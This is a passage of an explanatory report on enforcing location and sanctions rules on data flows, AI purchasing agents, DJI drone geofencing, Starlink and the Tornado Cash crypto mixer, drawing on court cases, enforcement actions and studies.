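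TikTok says its own monitoring found the data. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, the company credits the discovery to Project Clover, a programme that includes building three data centres in Europe, and says it promptly deleted the "minimal amount" involved and told the DPC. This supports the argument for detailed internal monitoring, because the company could see what an outsider could not. But oversight also depended heavily on the company's willingness to report what it found. A firm that expects a heavier penalty for reporting a problem has a reason not to monitor closely, so regulators may need to reward early disclosure.

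### When a provider's home state wants the data

Even if every copy of the data is in the declared country, someone elsewhere may have the power to demand it. The best-known example is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which grew out of a dispute over a 2013 American warrant for emails in Microsoft's data centre in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand over the emails, and an appeals court sided with it in 2016. Congress passed the Act while the case was before the Supreme Court.

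Under the CLOUD Act, a provider subject to American jurisdiction must disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States, so it can no longer refuse solely because the server is abroad. The authorities still need a warrant or another valid legal order, and the provider can challenge it.

An American order may require a provider to disclose personal data that European law forbids it to disclose. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty, although the GDPR may allow the transfer on other grounds.

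Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry on 10 June 2025. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never give French citizens' data to the American government without the French authorities' agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but added that it had never happened. Grahn (2025) similarly wrote in *Our Response to the Irish Data Protection Commission Decision on Data Transfers* that TikTok had never received a request from the Chinese authorities for European users' data and had never provided any. If true, both statements are reassuring about the past, but they don't remove either government's legal power to request the data.

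Providers have two main answers. The first is to let customers hold the encryption keys. If the manufacturer encrypted its order archive before uploading it and kept the key in Germany, an American provider could hand over only unreadable data. This works well for storage and backups but less well for an AI model, which ordinarily has to process the text of a request in readable form. The second answer, confidential computing, can keep readable data inside protected hardware, away from the provider's staff, but its protection depends on the chip's design and on who has physical access to it.

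The other answer is to set up separate local companies. In France, Orange and Capgemini created Bleu to offer Microsoft's cloud services, and Thales formed S3NS with Google. These companies are meant to keep control of the data in French rather than American hands. A European subsidiary wholly owned by an American company offers weaker protection, because a court may find that the parent controls the subsidiary's data. Even an independent local operator depends on its American supplier for software updates, and American courts may have some power over it if it also does business in the United States.

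Even if the purchasing agent's model moved to Frankfurt, an American order could therefore still cover any of the agent's requests that the provider had recorded. A provider that deleted each request after answering it would have less to disclose.

### Tracing data in a real government application

A company needs to know where its software sends data before it can make an honest declaration. OXD Labs, the experimental arm of the consultancy OXD, tried twice to automate this tracing for rules set by the government of British Columbia, Canada, and described both attempts in *Can a coding agent trace where government data goes?* (2026).

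The first was a conventional scanner that read program code and deployment files, followed sensitive data from one function to the next, and compared the destinations with a list of known providers. It did well on artificial test cases. On a live government application, it missed text messages, email, two data stores that also held queues of pending work, and a central logging system, none of which matched the categories its developers had defined. It also missed a flow to file storage because one part of the program created the connection and another part used it.

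OXD Labs then gave the job to a coding agent, which read the application's structure and looked for destinations without a signature for each one. The agent found integrations that a fixed list would have missed, but its results were inconsistent. Five runs on the same version of the code produced 0, 4, 1, 5 and 4 high-risk findings, and four of the five reports failed validation.

The redesign gave the agent fewer decisions. It still looks for data flows, identifies the provider, classifies the data and notes any region fixed in the code. Ordinary software then looks up where that provider stores data and calculates the risk. The agent doesn't see those location records, because it might otherwise recite an answer from memory. It must cite the relevant lines of code, and the software drops any finding that cites lines that don't exist. If the evidence doesn't establish a location, the report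 marks the location "unknown".

Policy questions caused a similar problem. In five runs where the agent could look up details of the rules as needed, it answered 2, 4, 3, 5 and 4 of the same six questions. OXD Labs now gives the agent the full policy text at the start.

These changes make the scoring repeatable, but the score still depends on whether the agent found the flow and classified it correctly. Checking quoted lines catches invented findings but not omitted ones. The method also covers only code and configuration, not live traffic. Many destinations are missing from the code because an administrator enters them during installation, so even a careful reader may be able to report only that the application sends data to an unknown address.

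### Agents that choose where data go

OXD Labs used an agent to investigate an ordinary application. Applying its results to investigations of agents is an inference, but the problem is probably harder there. In an ordinary application, a programmer usually decides which service receives a customer's address, whereas an agent's model may make that decision during the task.

A list of the purchasing agent's tools would show where data might go only if each tool had a fixed destination, and a web browser does not. Even a complete list would not show which data the agent sent on a given day. In the experiment with sensor readings, a route to the cloud was always available, but data went there only after the local model failed.

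An agent can also move information without copying a record. Suppose it reads a personnel file in Frankfurt and tells a supplier in Singapore that the usual buyer is on sick leave until March. An employee's health information has now left Germany, even though the file is still there. A filter that searched outgoing messages for copied records could easily miss this message.

The operator therefore needs controls while the agent is running. A gateway that carried all of the agent's outgoing traffic could block unapproved destinations and record what went to the approved ones. These records could help an honest operator discover a mistake, much as TikTok says its monitoring did. Withholding sensitive files from the agent would be safer than trying to recognise every possible paraphrase of them later.

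Those records would cover only the connections that passed through the gateway. If the purchasing broker forwarded the manufacturer's order to three other companies, the log in Frankfurt would show a single message to the broker.

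## Did geofencing keep drones out of restricted airspace?

Geofencing probably kept some careless pilots out of restricted airspace, but no known study has measured how many. The best-known system belonged to DJI, a Chinese manufacturer. Its drones make up 70 to 80 per cent of those in the United States, according to Commercial UAV News' *Dedrone's Mary Lou Smulders discusses the impact of DJI's geofencing decision*. DJI programmed its drones not to fly in areas marked as restricted on the company's map. In 2024 and 2025 it replaced most of these blocks with warnings.

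### How DJI's geofence worked

DJI introduced geofencing in 2013. Fortune (2015) explained that the drone used GPS to find its position and compared it with a map of no-fly zones. The pilot's app showed a warning in or near a zone, and the drone would not enter the zone. The startup AirMap helped add temporary restrictions, such as those around stadiums during sports events, from the US airspace regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A false GPS signal could still cause the drone to miscalculate its position.

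Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope*, describe four types of zone.

| Zone | What happened | How a pilot could proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The app showed a message | Keep flying |
| Enhanced Warning | The app showed a message and blocked the flight | Override the block in the app |
| Authorization | The app showed a message and blocked the flight | Unlock the zone with a verified DJI account |
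| Restricted | The drone would not fly | Ask DJI to unlock the zone |

At an airport, DJI drew a circle in which drones could not fly. Just outside it they could climb to 20 metres, and the height limit then rose with distance at 15 degrees, out to about a mile. A drone 200 metres beyond the circle could reach about 74 metres (20 + 200 × tan 15°).

### Who drew the map?

DJI drew the zones itself, and no regulator required it to. Its airport zones followed International Civil Aviation Organization standards, which did not always match the FAA's data. DJI revised the zones in 2018 after recommendations from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) and an association of airport executives, according to AOPA's *Study finds drones flying into danger*.

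DJI's private map could block lawful flights. The FAA can approve a flight near an airport within moments through an automated system called LAANC, but a pilot with that approval might still have had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to review the request. DJI acknowledged that this delayed public safety agencies doing lifesaving work.

The map could also miss places that needed protection. DJI added central Washington to its no-fly zones only after one of its Phantom drones crashed on the White House lawn in January 2015. In Tampa, Wallace and colleagues found that DJI's Warning Zones around three heliports had a radius of a tenth of a mile. The zones weren't necessarily centred on the helipads, so a drone could get close to a helicopter before the drone's pilot saw a message. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) notes more generally that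 a fence built from circles and polygons depends on how accurately those shapes fit the real area.

In October 2026, the military command of Lam Dong Province in Vietnam mapped the no-drone and restricted zones around Lien Khuong airport and put them on Google Earth, according to *No-drone zones near airports in central Vietnam mapped on Google Earth* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026). Pilots can check that map before a flight, but a drone can enforce the zones only if its manufacturer adds them to its software.

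### Why DJI replaced blocks with warnings

DJI replaced its flight restrictions with warnings first in Britain and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France, in January 2024. It did the same in the United States on 13 January 2025, for most consumer and business models. Restricted Zones there became Enhanced Warning Zones based on FAA data, so pilots would see an alert and decide whether to fly. DJI (2025) described this as "placing control back in the hands of the drone operators", whom regulators already held responsible for their flights.

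DJI gave other reasons in a second post. Using official data would end the mismatch with DJI's own zones, and pilots with FAA approval would no longer also have to wait for DJI. The company pointed out that regulators had more than a decade to make geofencing compulsory and chose other methods. It said the European change had produced "no evidence of increased risk", but cited no study.

The same post says the system had "always been an educational - not an enforcement - tool". This is hard to accept for Restricted Zones, because an earlier DJI web page, quoted by Wallace and colleagues, described zones that "prohibit flight" around airports, power plants and prisons.

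Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of global policy, called the decision "a remarkable shift in drone safety strategy with a potentially enormous impact", according to IDGA's *DJI removes key flight restriction software in US*. He was most worried about pilots who know little about airspace rules. Tom Adams of DroneShield predicted more flights in restricted airspace, but his company sells equipment for detecting and stopping drones, so it had a commercial interest in that prediction.

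Some critics suspected a political motive, because Congress was considering measures that could in effect ban sales of new DJI drones. Hunterbrook's *CHINA’S DJI, WORLD’S LARGEST DRONE MANUFACTURER, NO LONGER BLOCKS FLIGHTS OVER AIRPORTS* linked DJI's decision to stop blocking flights to those measures. DJI denied a political motive, and it had begun the same change in Europe a year earlier, which supports the denial.

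On 9 January 2025, four days before the change to DJI's geofencing in the United States, a small drone tore a hole in the wing of a plane fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. The drone was a DJI model, according to EurAsian Times' *Beijing Removes "Geo-Fencing" From DJI Drones In The U.S*. The collision made the decision to change the system look reckless, but it also showed that the old system had not prevented a dangerous flight in temporarily closed airspace.

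### Evidence from radio sensors

The most direct evidence comes from Tampa, Florida, where Wallace and colleagues put AeroScope, a DJI radio receiver, on a roof for 19 days in early 2018. AeroScope picks up the link between a DJI drone and its controller and shows where both are. It recorded 258 usable detections from 77 drones.

None of these detections was in a Restricted Zone, and only two were in Authorization Zones. Half of them, 129, were in Enhanced Warning Zones, where the pilot had to dismiss a message before flying. In all, 227 were inside at least one Warning Zone. Wallace and colleagues conclude that geofencing works only if it restricts the flight in some way. AVweb reported that a study at Daytona Beach reached the same conclusion in 2018.

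Neither finding proves that the blocks kept pilots out. The Tampa study had no comparison group of drones without a fence, and the zones differed in size and location as well as strictness. Perhaps few pilots wanted to fly beside a runway even without a block. The result is still a bad sign for the 2025 change, because DJI moved its strictest zones into the category whose restrictions pilots had often overridden.

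Researchers also measured risky flying while the blocks were active. In nearly 460,000 drone flights around Dallas-Fort Worth Airport between August 2018 and July 2021, they found 24, or about one in 19,000, in which a drone came within 500 feet of a piloted aircraft (Unmanned Airspace's *Embry Riddle research gathers objective evidence to support pilot drone sightings*).

ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), an FAA-sponsored study, used receivers to detect drone flights in Indiana and Florida between November 2023 and November 2024. Near many airports, the FAA divides the airspace into a grid and sets a maximum height for each square. At Daytona Beach, 48 per cent of 335 flights exceeded the limit, and 47 per cent matched no approval in LAANC, the FAA's automated authorization system. At Terre Haute, Indiana, 26 per cent of 376 flights exceeded the limit,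 and 68 per cent had no matching approval. Some of these pilots may have had another kind of permission, which the researchers could not check.

ASSURE also detected two DJI drones in Indianapolis on 24 July 2024, while the FAA had closed the airspace for a VIP visit. The researchers suspected one was a police drone. The other had a poor view of the protected site, which suggested it was not there for security. The researchers could not establish whether its pilot had permission.

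ASSURE warned that removing DJI's geofence raised further safety concerns. But it had finished collecting data before the removal took effect in the United States, so it could not measure the effect.

### Incident reports before and after the change

Reports of drones near American airports rose immediately after the change, from 327 in the first quarter of 2024 to 411 in the same quarter of 2025, an increase of 26 per cent (FAA counts, cited in Drone Industry Review, 2025). The first-quarter count then fell to 320 in 2026, slightly lower than before the change (Magill, 2026, *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*). If the missing blocks had caused the increase, it should have lasted.

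The doubling in Magill's title is largely seasonal, because people fly more drones in warm weather. There were 601 reports in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 617 a year earlier. Magill also gives a count of 382 for the last quarter of 2019, when DJI's blocks were in force, compared with 304 for the last quarter of 2025.

These figures don't show that the blocks were useless, because the number of drones changed over the same years, Remote ID became compulsory, and pilots received DJI's new zones only when they updated their apps. The counts also depend on what people think they saw. In June 2026 an airliner's crew reported a possible drone near Newark, but the FAA found no evidence of an unauthorised one. Three days later a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet on the way into New York, and an inspection found no damage.

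Germany's figures are also hard to interpret. Its air traffic control service counted 166 sightings at 15 international airports in the first half of 2026, up from 101 a year earlier (*Mehr Drohnensichtungen an deutschen Flughäfen* (2026)). Berlin had 28 of the sightings, seven of which interrupted flights. Both national counts come from after DJI changed its German zones in January 2024, so they can't be used to compare sightings before and after the change.

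Wildfire data have the same weakness. The US Forest Service recorded 218 drone sightings over fires in 2025, compared with 125 in the previous seven years combined, according to *Record Drone Sightings Forced Wildfire Airspace Shutdowns Last Year* (2026). But 184 of the 218 were at the Los Angeles fires, which began before the change and continued after it.

Drones from other makers complicate the comparison further. According to *DJI no longer prevents its drones from entering restricted airspace*, other brands did not use geofencing. The Debrief found that most encounters American pilots reported in early 2025 involved ordinary commercial or hobby drones. However, pilots can rarely identify a drone's manufacturer from the cockpit. To isolate the effect of geofencing, researchers would need sensor data from the same places before and after DJI's change, with drones that never had geofencing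 as a comparison group.

### What regulators use instead

American regulators rely mainly on identifying the pilot. Remote ID requires a drone to broadcast its identity and position, and the location of the pilot or take-off point, so that nearby police can find whoever is responsible. DJI compares it to a licence plate. According to Flying, ASSURE's study found that Remote ID's short range and low adoption limit its usefulness, and many flights end before anyone could intervene.

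Identification and geofencing can also fail together if both depend on the same software. In October 2026, DJI warned of a pirated version of its flight app that lets drones take off in banned zones and turns off Remote ID (Seyfferth, 2026, *DJI warnt vor einer Raubkopie seiner Drohnen-App, die Flugverbote aushebelt*).

European rules rely more on the map. National governments define the zones, and EASA's *Geo-Zones*, guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, tells pilots to check them before every flight. Since January 2024, according to DJI, manufacturers have had to let users download and display the official zone data. Under this "geo-awareness" requirement, the map comes from public authorities, unlike DJI's original zones, but displaying a zone does not keep a drone out of it. The Tampa results suggest that many pilots will see the warning and fly anyway.

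Penalties are meant to deter those pilots. The FAA (2026) can impose fines of up to $75,000 per violation and suspend or revoke a pilot's licence. It announced 18 fines of $1,771 to $36,770 for flights between 2023 and 2025, and action against eight pilots' licences. The largest fine was for a flight near aircraft fighting a wildfire in April 2023, and the pilot did not receive it until 2025. A new 2026 policy requires legal action when a drone flight endangers the public, violates airspace restrictions or furthers another crime.

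Careless pilots still seem to have little reason to expect a fine. The FAA received 1,864 reports of drones near airports in 2025 alone, far more than the 18 fines. These numbers don't give the share of offenders who are fined, because many of the reports may have been mistaken and the fines cover other kinds of offence too.

Governments are also preparing to stop drones by force. In November 2026 the US Department of Transportation set up a process for federal agencies to choose and deploy equipment that can detect, track, disable or take over unauthorised drones (Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026)). This equipment doesn't require the drone manufacturer's cooperation, but it has to be near each protected site, and its operators have to avoid endangering other aircraft.

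### Refusal by a service

A device's owner can always tamper with a boundary built into it, but changing the device won't remove a boundary that a service enforces. For example, SpaceX can withhold its Starlink satellite internet from a whole region without touching any equipment there, because a terminal is useless without the satellites and SpaceX needs to know roughly where a terminal is to serve it. In 2022 Ukraine wanted to use Starlink for an attack near Russian-occupied Crimea. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, later said the company had never activated service there and had declined a request to do so.

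Withholding service by area affects friends and enemies alike when they are in the same place. In February 2024 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that Russian troops were using Starlink terminals in occupied territory. Switching off service along the front line would have disconnected Ukrainian units as well. To cut off only the Russian troops, SpaceX would have to decide which terminals to serve as well as where, for instance with a list of approved terminals. Someone would then have to keep the list accurate and deal with captured equipment.

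Both kinds of boundary depend on a company's continued consent. DJI removed its blocks by changing an app, and no law prevented it. The United States now has little goodwill with DJI if it wants them back. Popa (2026) reported in *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* that the Federal Communications Commission had proposed retroactively banning certain DJI models, including those with thermal cameras. A service provider can change its policy even faster, because it doesn't have to wait for users to install an update.

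For software agents, the closest equivalent of DJI's fence is a location or destination check in the harness. By analogy, this check should stop an employee from accidentally sending the German manufacturer's purchasing agent to a forbidden supplier, if it blocks the order instead of only displaying a warning. But a manufacturer that controls the harness could remove the check. A model provider or bank that refused the agent's requests would be harder to bypass, as Starlink is, although the manufacturer might switch to another provider.

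Geofencing is easier for drones because the rules for airspace near airports restrict where a drone can fly, and the FAA publishes a map of the relevant places. The purchasing agent can run in Frankfurt and order from a supplier in Singapore, so its location doesn't show whether the order is allowed. Its operator would need an up-to-date list of permitted counterparties and the rules that apply to them, and has no equivalent of the FAA map to rely on.

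## How have sanctions been enforced on crypto networks?

Sanctions on crypto networks have worked best where users depended on a company, and worst where software ran without one. They come closer than airspace rules to what the German purchasing agent needs, because the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of people and organisations that Americans must not deal with. This list, known as the SDN list, has included crypto addresses since 2018. OFAC also enforces embargoes on whole places, such as Iran and Cuba. These are harder to apply to crypto, because an address doesn't show which country its owner is in.

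### Who can refuse a payment?

A blockchain is a public record of transactions that many independent computers maintain together. Suppose the purchasing agent pays a supplier through Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains.

1. The agent's wallet, a program that holds a secret key, signs the payment. The wallet's public address works like an account number.
2. The payment may go to a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that runs automatically when someone sends it a transaction.
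3. Most people reach a smart contract through a front end, an ordinary website that prepares the transaction for the wallet to sign. Someone with enough technical skill can skip the website.
4. Block producers add the transaction to the record. About every 12 seconds, Ethereum picks one computer, called a validator, to propose the next block of transactions. Most validators take a finished block from a specialist builder, through an intermediary called a relay.
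5. If the payment is in a stablecoin, a token that a company promises to redeem for a dollar, the company's own smart contract moves the balance.

| Part | Who controls it | Can that party refuse a user? |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet on the user's device | The user | No, though the software company can withhold support and online services |
| Account at an exchange | The exchange | Yes |
| Front end | The website's owner | Yes, but the user may reach the contract another way |
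| Changeable smart contract | Whoever holds the administrator's key | Yes, if the code allows it |
| Unchangeable smart contract | Nobody | No |
| Block production | Many validators, with a few large builders and relays | Each can leave a transaction out, but another can include it |
| Stablecoin | The issuer | Yes, by freezing the balance at an address |

### How Tornado Cash worked

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides where crypto came from. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 or 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a shared pool, along with a coded version of a secret. Later the user proves that they know the secret for one of the deposits, without revealing which one, and withdraws the same amount to a new address. Every deposit in a pool is the same size, so an observer can't use the amount to match a withdrawal to a deposit. The match is still obvious if the pool has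 only one user, so the protection depends on many people using it.

The new address needs money for the network's fee, and sending it some could reveal the link. Third parties called relayers solve this by paying the fee and taking a cut of the withdrawal.

Tornado Cash's developers could change its pool contracts at first. They gave up that power in 2020 in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, as Judge Don Willett recounted in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). At least twenty contracts became permanently unchangeable, though the system for registering relayers could still be changed.

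### The 2022 designation

OFAC put the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash on the SDN list on 8 August 2022. The U.S. Department of the Treasury said in *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking team. Elliptic, a blockchain analysis company, estimated the laundered total at about $1.5 billion. The designation covered the website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address. Americans could not use any of these without a licence, but they could still read and copy the code.

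Lawful users lost the service too. One of them, Tyler Almeida, had donated to the Ukrainian war effort through Tornado Cash because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him.

*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) counted every deposit and withdrawal in the official pools on three blockchains from January 2020 to June 2025. Before the sanctions, the Ethereum pools averaged more than 3,800 deposits and 2,200 withdrawals a week. Within a month of the sanctions, activity on all three blockchains had fallen by more than 90 per cent. It later settled in the low hundreds of transactions a week on Ethereum and on BNB Smart Chain, a blockchain associated with the Binance exchange. The Ethereum pools had held more than 200,000 ether and lost over two-thirds of it within 18 months, with the pool for the largest deposits emptying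 fastest.

The contracts kept working throughout this period, so something else caused the fall in usage. Major wallets disabled the front end or displayed warnings, and some companies that connect wallets to the blockchain refused to pass on Tornado Cash transactions. Well-known developers also distanced themselves from the project. Cristodaro and colleagues did not measure how much each of these contributed, but they found that usage on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, which have weaker ties to American companies, fell almost as far as on Ethereum. They suggest this is because the same wallet software serves all three.

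Front-end blocking also affected people who had done nothing wrong. After Tornado Cash was designated, a prankster sent small amounts from it to celebrities' addresses. The front end of Aave, a lending service, screened visitors' addresses and blocked some of the recipients. Nobody can decline an incoming payment on Ethereum, so an agent that holds its own wallet could lose access to services in the same way.

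The usage figures are limited evidence because Cristodaro and colleagues had no comparable mixer that escaped sanctions and could not see where former users went. Some criminals found other routes. According to a 2025 DL News headline, Lazarus had laundered $900 million in stolen crypto through Thorchain, a decentralised exchange network.

### Can the government block something nobody owns?

Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury in *Van Loon v. Department of Treasury*. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas ruled for the government in August 2023, but an appeals court reversed that decision on 26 November 2024.

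The case depended on the meaning of "property" in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Writing for the three judges, Willett reasoned that property must be capable of being owned and that owners can normally exclude other people, but nobody could exclude anyone from the unchangeable pools. He added that the sanctions had not stopped the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money.

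The lower court had compared the contracts to a vending machine, which also makes sales without a person present. The appeals court answered that the contracts, unlike a vending machine, have no owner, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025).

The decision is narrow. Willett noted that developers could disconnect a changeable contract if they chose to obey sanctions, so the reasoning would not protect most software. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* points out that the judges also did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that the government could sanction. Congress could amend the 1977 law to cover ownerless code, but legally blocking the code would not stop it from running.

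The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. It described the removal as a use of its discretion (WorldECR, *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge*, 2025). Government lawyers told the Texas court the same day that the case was moot (U.S. Department of Justice, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, 2025). The users objected that the Treasury could impose the sanctions again. In April the judge agreed and barred the Treasury from doing so (DL News, *Tornado Cash prevails in court as judge bars new sanctions*).

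Usage did not recover. The abstract of the study by Cristodaro and colleagues mentions a partial rebound, but their weekly counts to June 2025 show none. A mixer that has lost most of its users gives new ones little protection, so they have reason to stay away even when using it is legal.

### The developers

Prosecutors pursued individuals even though the court's ruling protected code. When the Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash, it kept one developer, Roman Semenov, on the sanctions list, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*. He also faced US charges and was still at large in April 2025.

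On 6 August 2025 a New York jury convicted another founder, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, said the business had moved more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds. The jury could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and conspiring to violate sanctions, according to Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted* (2025). Prosecutors may retry a defendant on charges that leave a jury deadlocked. A Dutch court convicted a third developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in 2024, and he appealed.

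Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions* concludes that the ruling in the users' case left prosecutors' powers largely untouched. Another mixer case supports this conclusion. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, Bitcoin Fog's operator. The judges found that the government had adequately tied his conduct to the city, even though the service ran online.

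### Filtering at the block level

Some relays and builders responded to the 2022 sanctions by excluding transactions that involved listed addresses. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) classified relays by whether they had announced compliance with OFAC sanctions. When Ethereum's current way of producing blocks began in September 2022, complying relays supplied more than 80 per cent of relayed blocks. MEV Watch, a tracking site, put their share of all blocks at about 79 per cent on 21 November 2022 and 47 per cent by mid-February 2023, after validators had begun to use new relays that did not filter transactions.

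A relay's promise to comply is an imperfect measure, because every relay that made one still let some forbidden transactions through, though the same study found that this happened much less often than at other relays. *SoK* (2022), a survey of the field, identified one reason. Before 8 November 2022, only the relay run by Flashbots was fully compliant, although three others claimed to be. When OFAC added new addresses that day, none of the four updated its filter promptly. Nobody could remove the forbidden transactions afterwards because the record is permanent. An agent that screens its suppliers against a stored copy of a sanctions list could also miss new additions.

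A sanctioned transaction only has to wait for a producer that doesn't filter. If a share *f* of blocks is filtered and the producers take turns at random, the average wait is

1 / (1 − *f*) blocks.

Filtering delays a sanctioned transaction but would stop it only if every block excluded it. The average wait is five blocks, or one minute, if 80 per cent of blocks exclude the transaction, and 100 blocks, or 20 minutes, if 99 per cent do.

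Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues found in *Blockchain Censorship* (2024) that producers who obeyed the sanctions made 46 per cent of Ethereum blocks, and that affected transactions took 85 per cent longer on average to enter the record. The formula gives the same increase for a share of 46 per cent (1 / 0.54 ≈ 1.85). The match is partly luck, because the share changed from month to month and the formula ignores fees and congestion.

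The formula also assumes that different parties keep taking turns assembling blocks. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) cites evidence that two builders assembled more than 80 per cent of Ethereum's blocks in 2024 and 2025. If both filtered out sanctioned users' transactions, those transactions would take much longer to get through. The paper proposes a rule under which a builder could leave a transaction out of one block, but the network would reject the next block if the transaction was still missing. Filtering would then delay a sanctioned user's transaction by about 12 seconds. The proof that this works assumes all participants act rationally in their own financial interest.

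Filtering can be stricter where fewer parties can build blocks. On BNB Smart Chain, only approved builders may submit blocks, and *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) found that these builders routinely drop valid transactions that would reduce their profit. A government able to pressure these builders could try to make them drop sanctioned transactions too.

### Companies that knew where their users were

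OFAC has found it easier to enforce sanctions against companies. Its first settlement with a digital currency business was with BitGo, a California wallet provider. BitGo recorded users' IP addresses at login for security but didn't use them to screen for sanctions. From 2018 it asked new customers which country they were in and generally accepted their answers without checking them. OFAC (2020) found that BitGo had processed 183 transactions for people who appeared to be in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria.

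BitGo paid a penalty of $98,830, almost eleven times the total value of the transactions at issue ($9,127.79). The legal maximum was about $53 million. OFAC reduced the penalty partly because BitGo was small, cooperated and introduced new controls, including IP blocking. BitGo was not exempt even though its service was non-custodial, meaning that it didn't hold customers' money.

Similar cases followed.

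| Company | Settlement with OFAC | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| BitPay, payment processor | $507,375 (February 2021) | It screened merchants but not their customers, although it had location data on both |
| Bittrex, exchange | $24.3 million (October 2022) | It compared customers' names with the SDN list but ignored addresses in embargoed places |
| Kraken, exchange | $362,159 (November 2022) | It checked IP addresses when customers signed up but not when they later traded |
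| Binance, exchange | $968.6 million (November 2023) | It matched American customers with traders in embargoed places and knew that users were evading its controls |
| Exodus, wallet software | $3.1 million (December 2025) | It gave customer support to users in Iran |

Crowell & Moring's *OFAC's First Enforcement Actions Against Digital Currency Service Providers* (2021) attributes both the BitGo and BitPay cases to a failure to use IP data. In BitPay's case, buyers in sanctioned places paid merchants about $129,000.

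Of the sanctions cases, Binance's involved the software most like an agent that picks its own counterparties. The exchange's software paired buyers and sellers automatically, so an American could trade with someone in Iran without either knowing. OFAC held Binance responsible because the exchange ran the matching system and had the information to prevent such trades.

The Exodus case shows that OFAC can also act against a company whose software runs on the customer's device. The company could not take back the wallets, but its support staff could have declined to help. During OFAC's investigation, Exodus reported that it had begun blocking IP addresses from embargoed places, according to Sidley's *U.S. Office of Foreign Assets Control Enforcement Actions Highlight Sanctions* (2021).

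### What the Treasury expects of location screening

OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, asks each company for controls that match its risks rather than prescribing one system. Its settlement with BitGo emphasises screening against sanctions lists and blocking IP addresses. A customer's stated location is not enough when the company holds data that contradict it. American companies are also strictly liable, so OFAC can penalise them for violations they didn't know about.

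OFAC's October 2021 guidance for the industry suggests detecting people who hide behind VPNs by comparing IP addresses with those of known VPN services and looking for improbable logins, such as one from the United States followed shortly by another from Japan. It also recommends checking other information a company holds, including postal addresses and email domains. In its settlement with Kraken, OFAC added that a company should keep checking after a customer signs up.

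An exchange that runs these checks on an agent sees the host's address, not the user's, as with the shopping agent in Virginia that acted for a person in Paris. The agent's operator might know the user's location, because it can see where the orders come from. By analogy with BitGo, an operator subject to American law could face enforcement action if it kept such records for security but never screened them for sanctions.

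### Freezing stablecoins

Unlike block producers, stablecoin issuers such as Circle (USDC) and Tether (USDT) can freeze the tokens held at an address by adding it to a blacklist in their smart contracts. The tokens stay visible at that address, but the contract blocks any transfer of them, whichever wallet, front end or block producer the owner uses.

In August 2022, Circle froze about $75,000 in USDC at the listed Tornado Cash addresses. Tether waited for instructions from law enforcement until December 2023, when it adopted a policy of freezing tokens at all addresses on the SDN list. AMLBot, a compliance company, counted about $3.3 billion frozen by Tether from 2023 to 2025, compared with $109 million by Circle. Most freezes follow suspected theft or fraud, so these totals do not measure sanctions enforcement alone.

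The owner of a targeted address can avoid a freeze by moving the stablecoins first or exchanging them for ether, which no company can freeze. Tether's procedure has involved one public transaction to propose a freeze and another to carry it out, and AMLBot estimated in 2025 that about $78 million had left targeted addresses between the two. Freezing can also affect other users' trades, because block builders have an incentive to avoid trades through addresses or pools that an issuer might freeze, according to *MEV in Binance Builder*.

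The GENIUS Act, which became US law in July 2025, makes this ability a legal requirement. It treats approved stablecoin issuers as financial institutions under anti-money-laundering law. They must run a sanctions compliance programme and be technically able to freeze, seize or destroy tokens when they receive a lawful order. Foreign issuers must be able to obey such orders if their tokens are to be offered in the United States. The Act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

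The Treasury wants Congress to go further and pass a "hold law" that would let financial institutions temporarily freeze suspicious assets. It made the request in a report that also accepts that mixers have lawful uses, according to Stocktwits' *US Treasury Softens Stance On Crypto Mixers, Citing Legitimate Privacy Needs*.

### Does code escape, or do users need a company?

One reading of this history is that territorial controls don't work on code without an operator. The Tornado Cash contracts never stopped working, the appeals court found nothing the government could block, and filtering only delayed sanctioned transactions.

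The other interpretation is that control works wherever users need a company. The mixer's activity fell by more than 90% within a month, although no one had changed the pools' code. Many users evidently relied on familiar wallets and websites or feared prosecution, and anyone who held stablecoins depended on the issuer.

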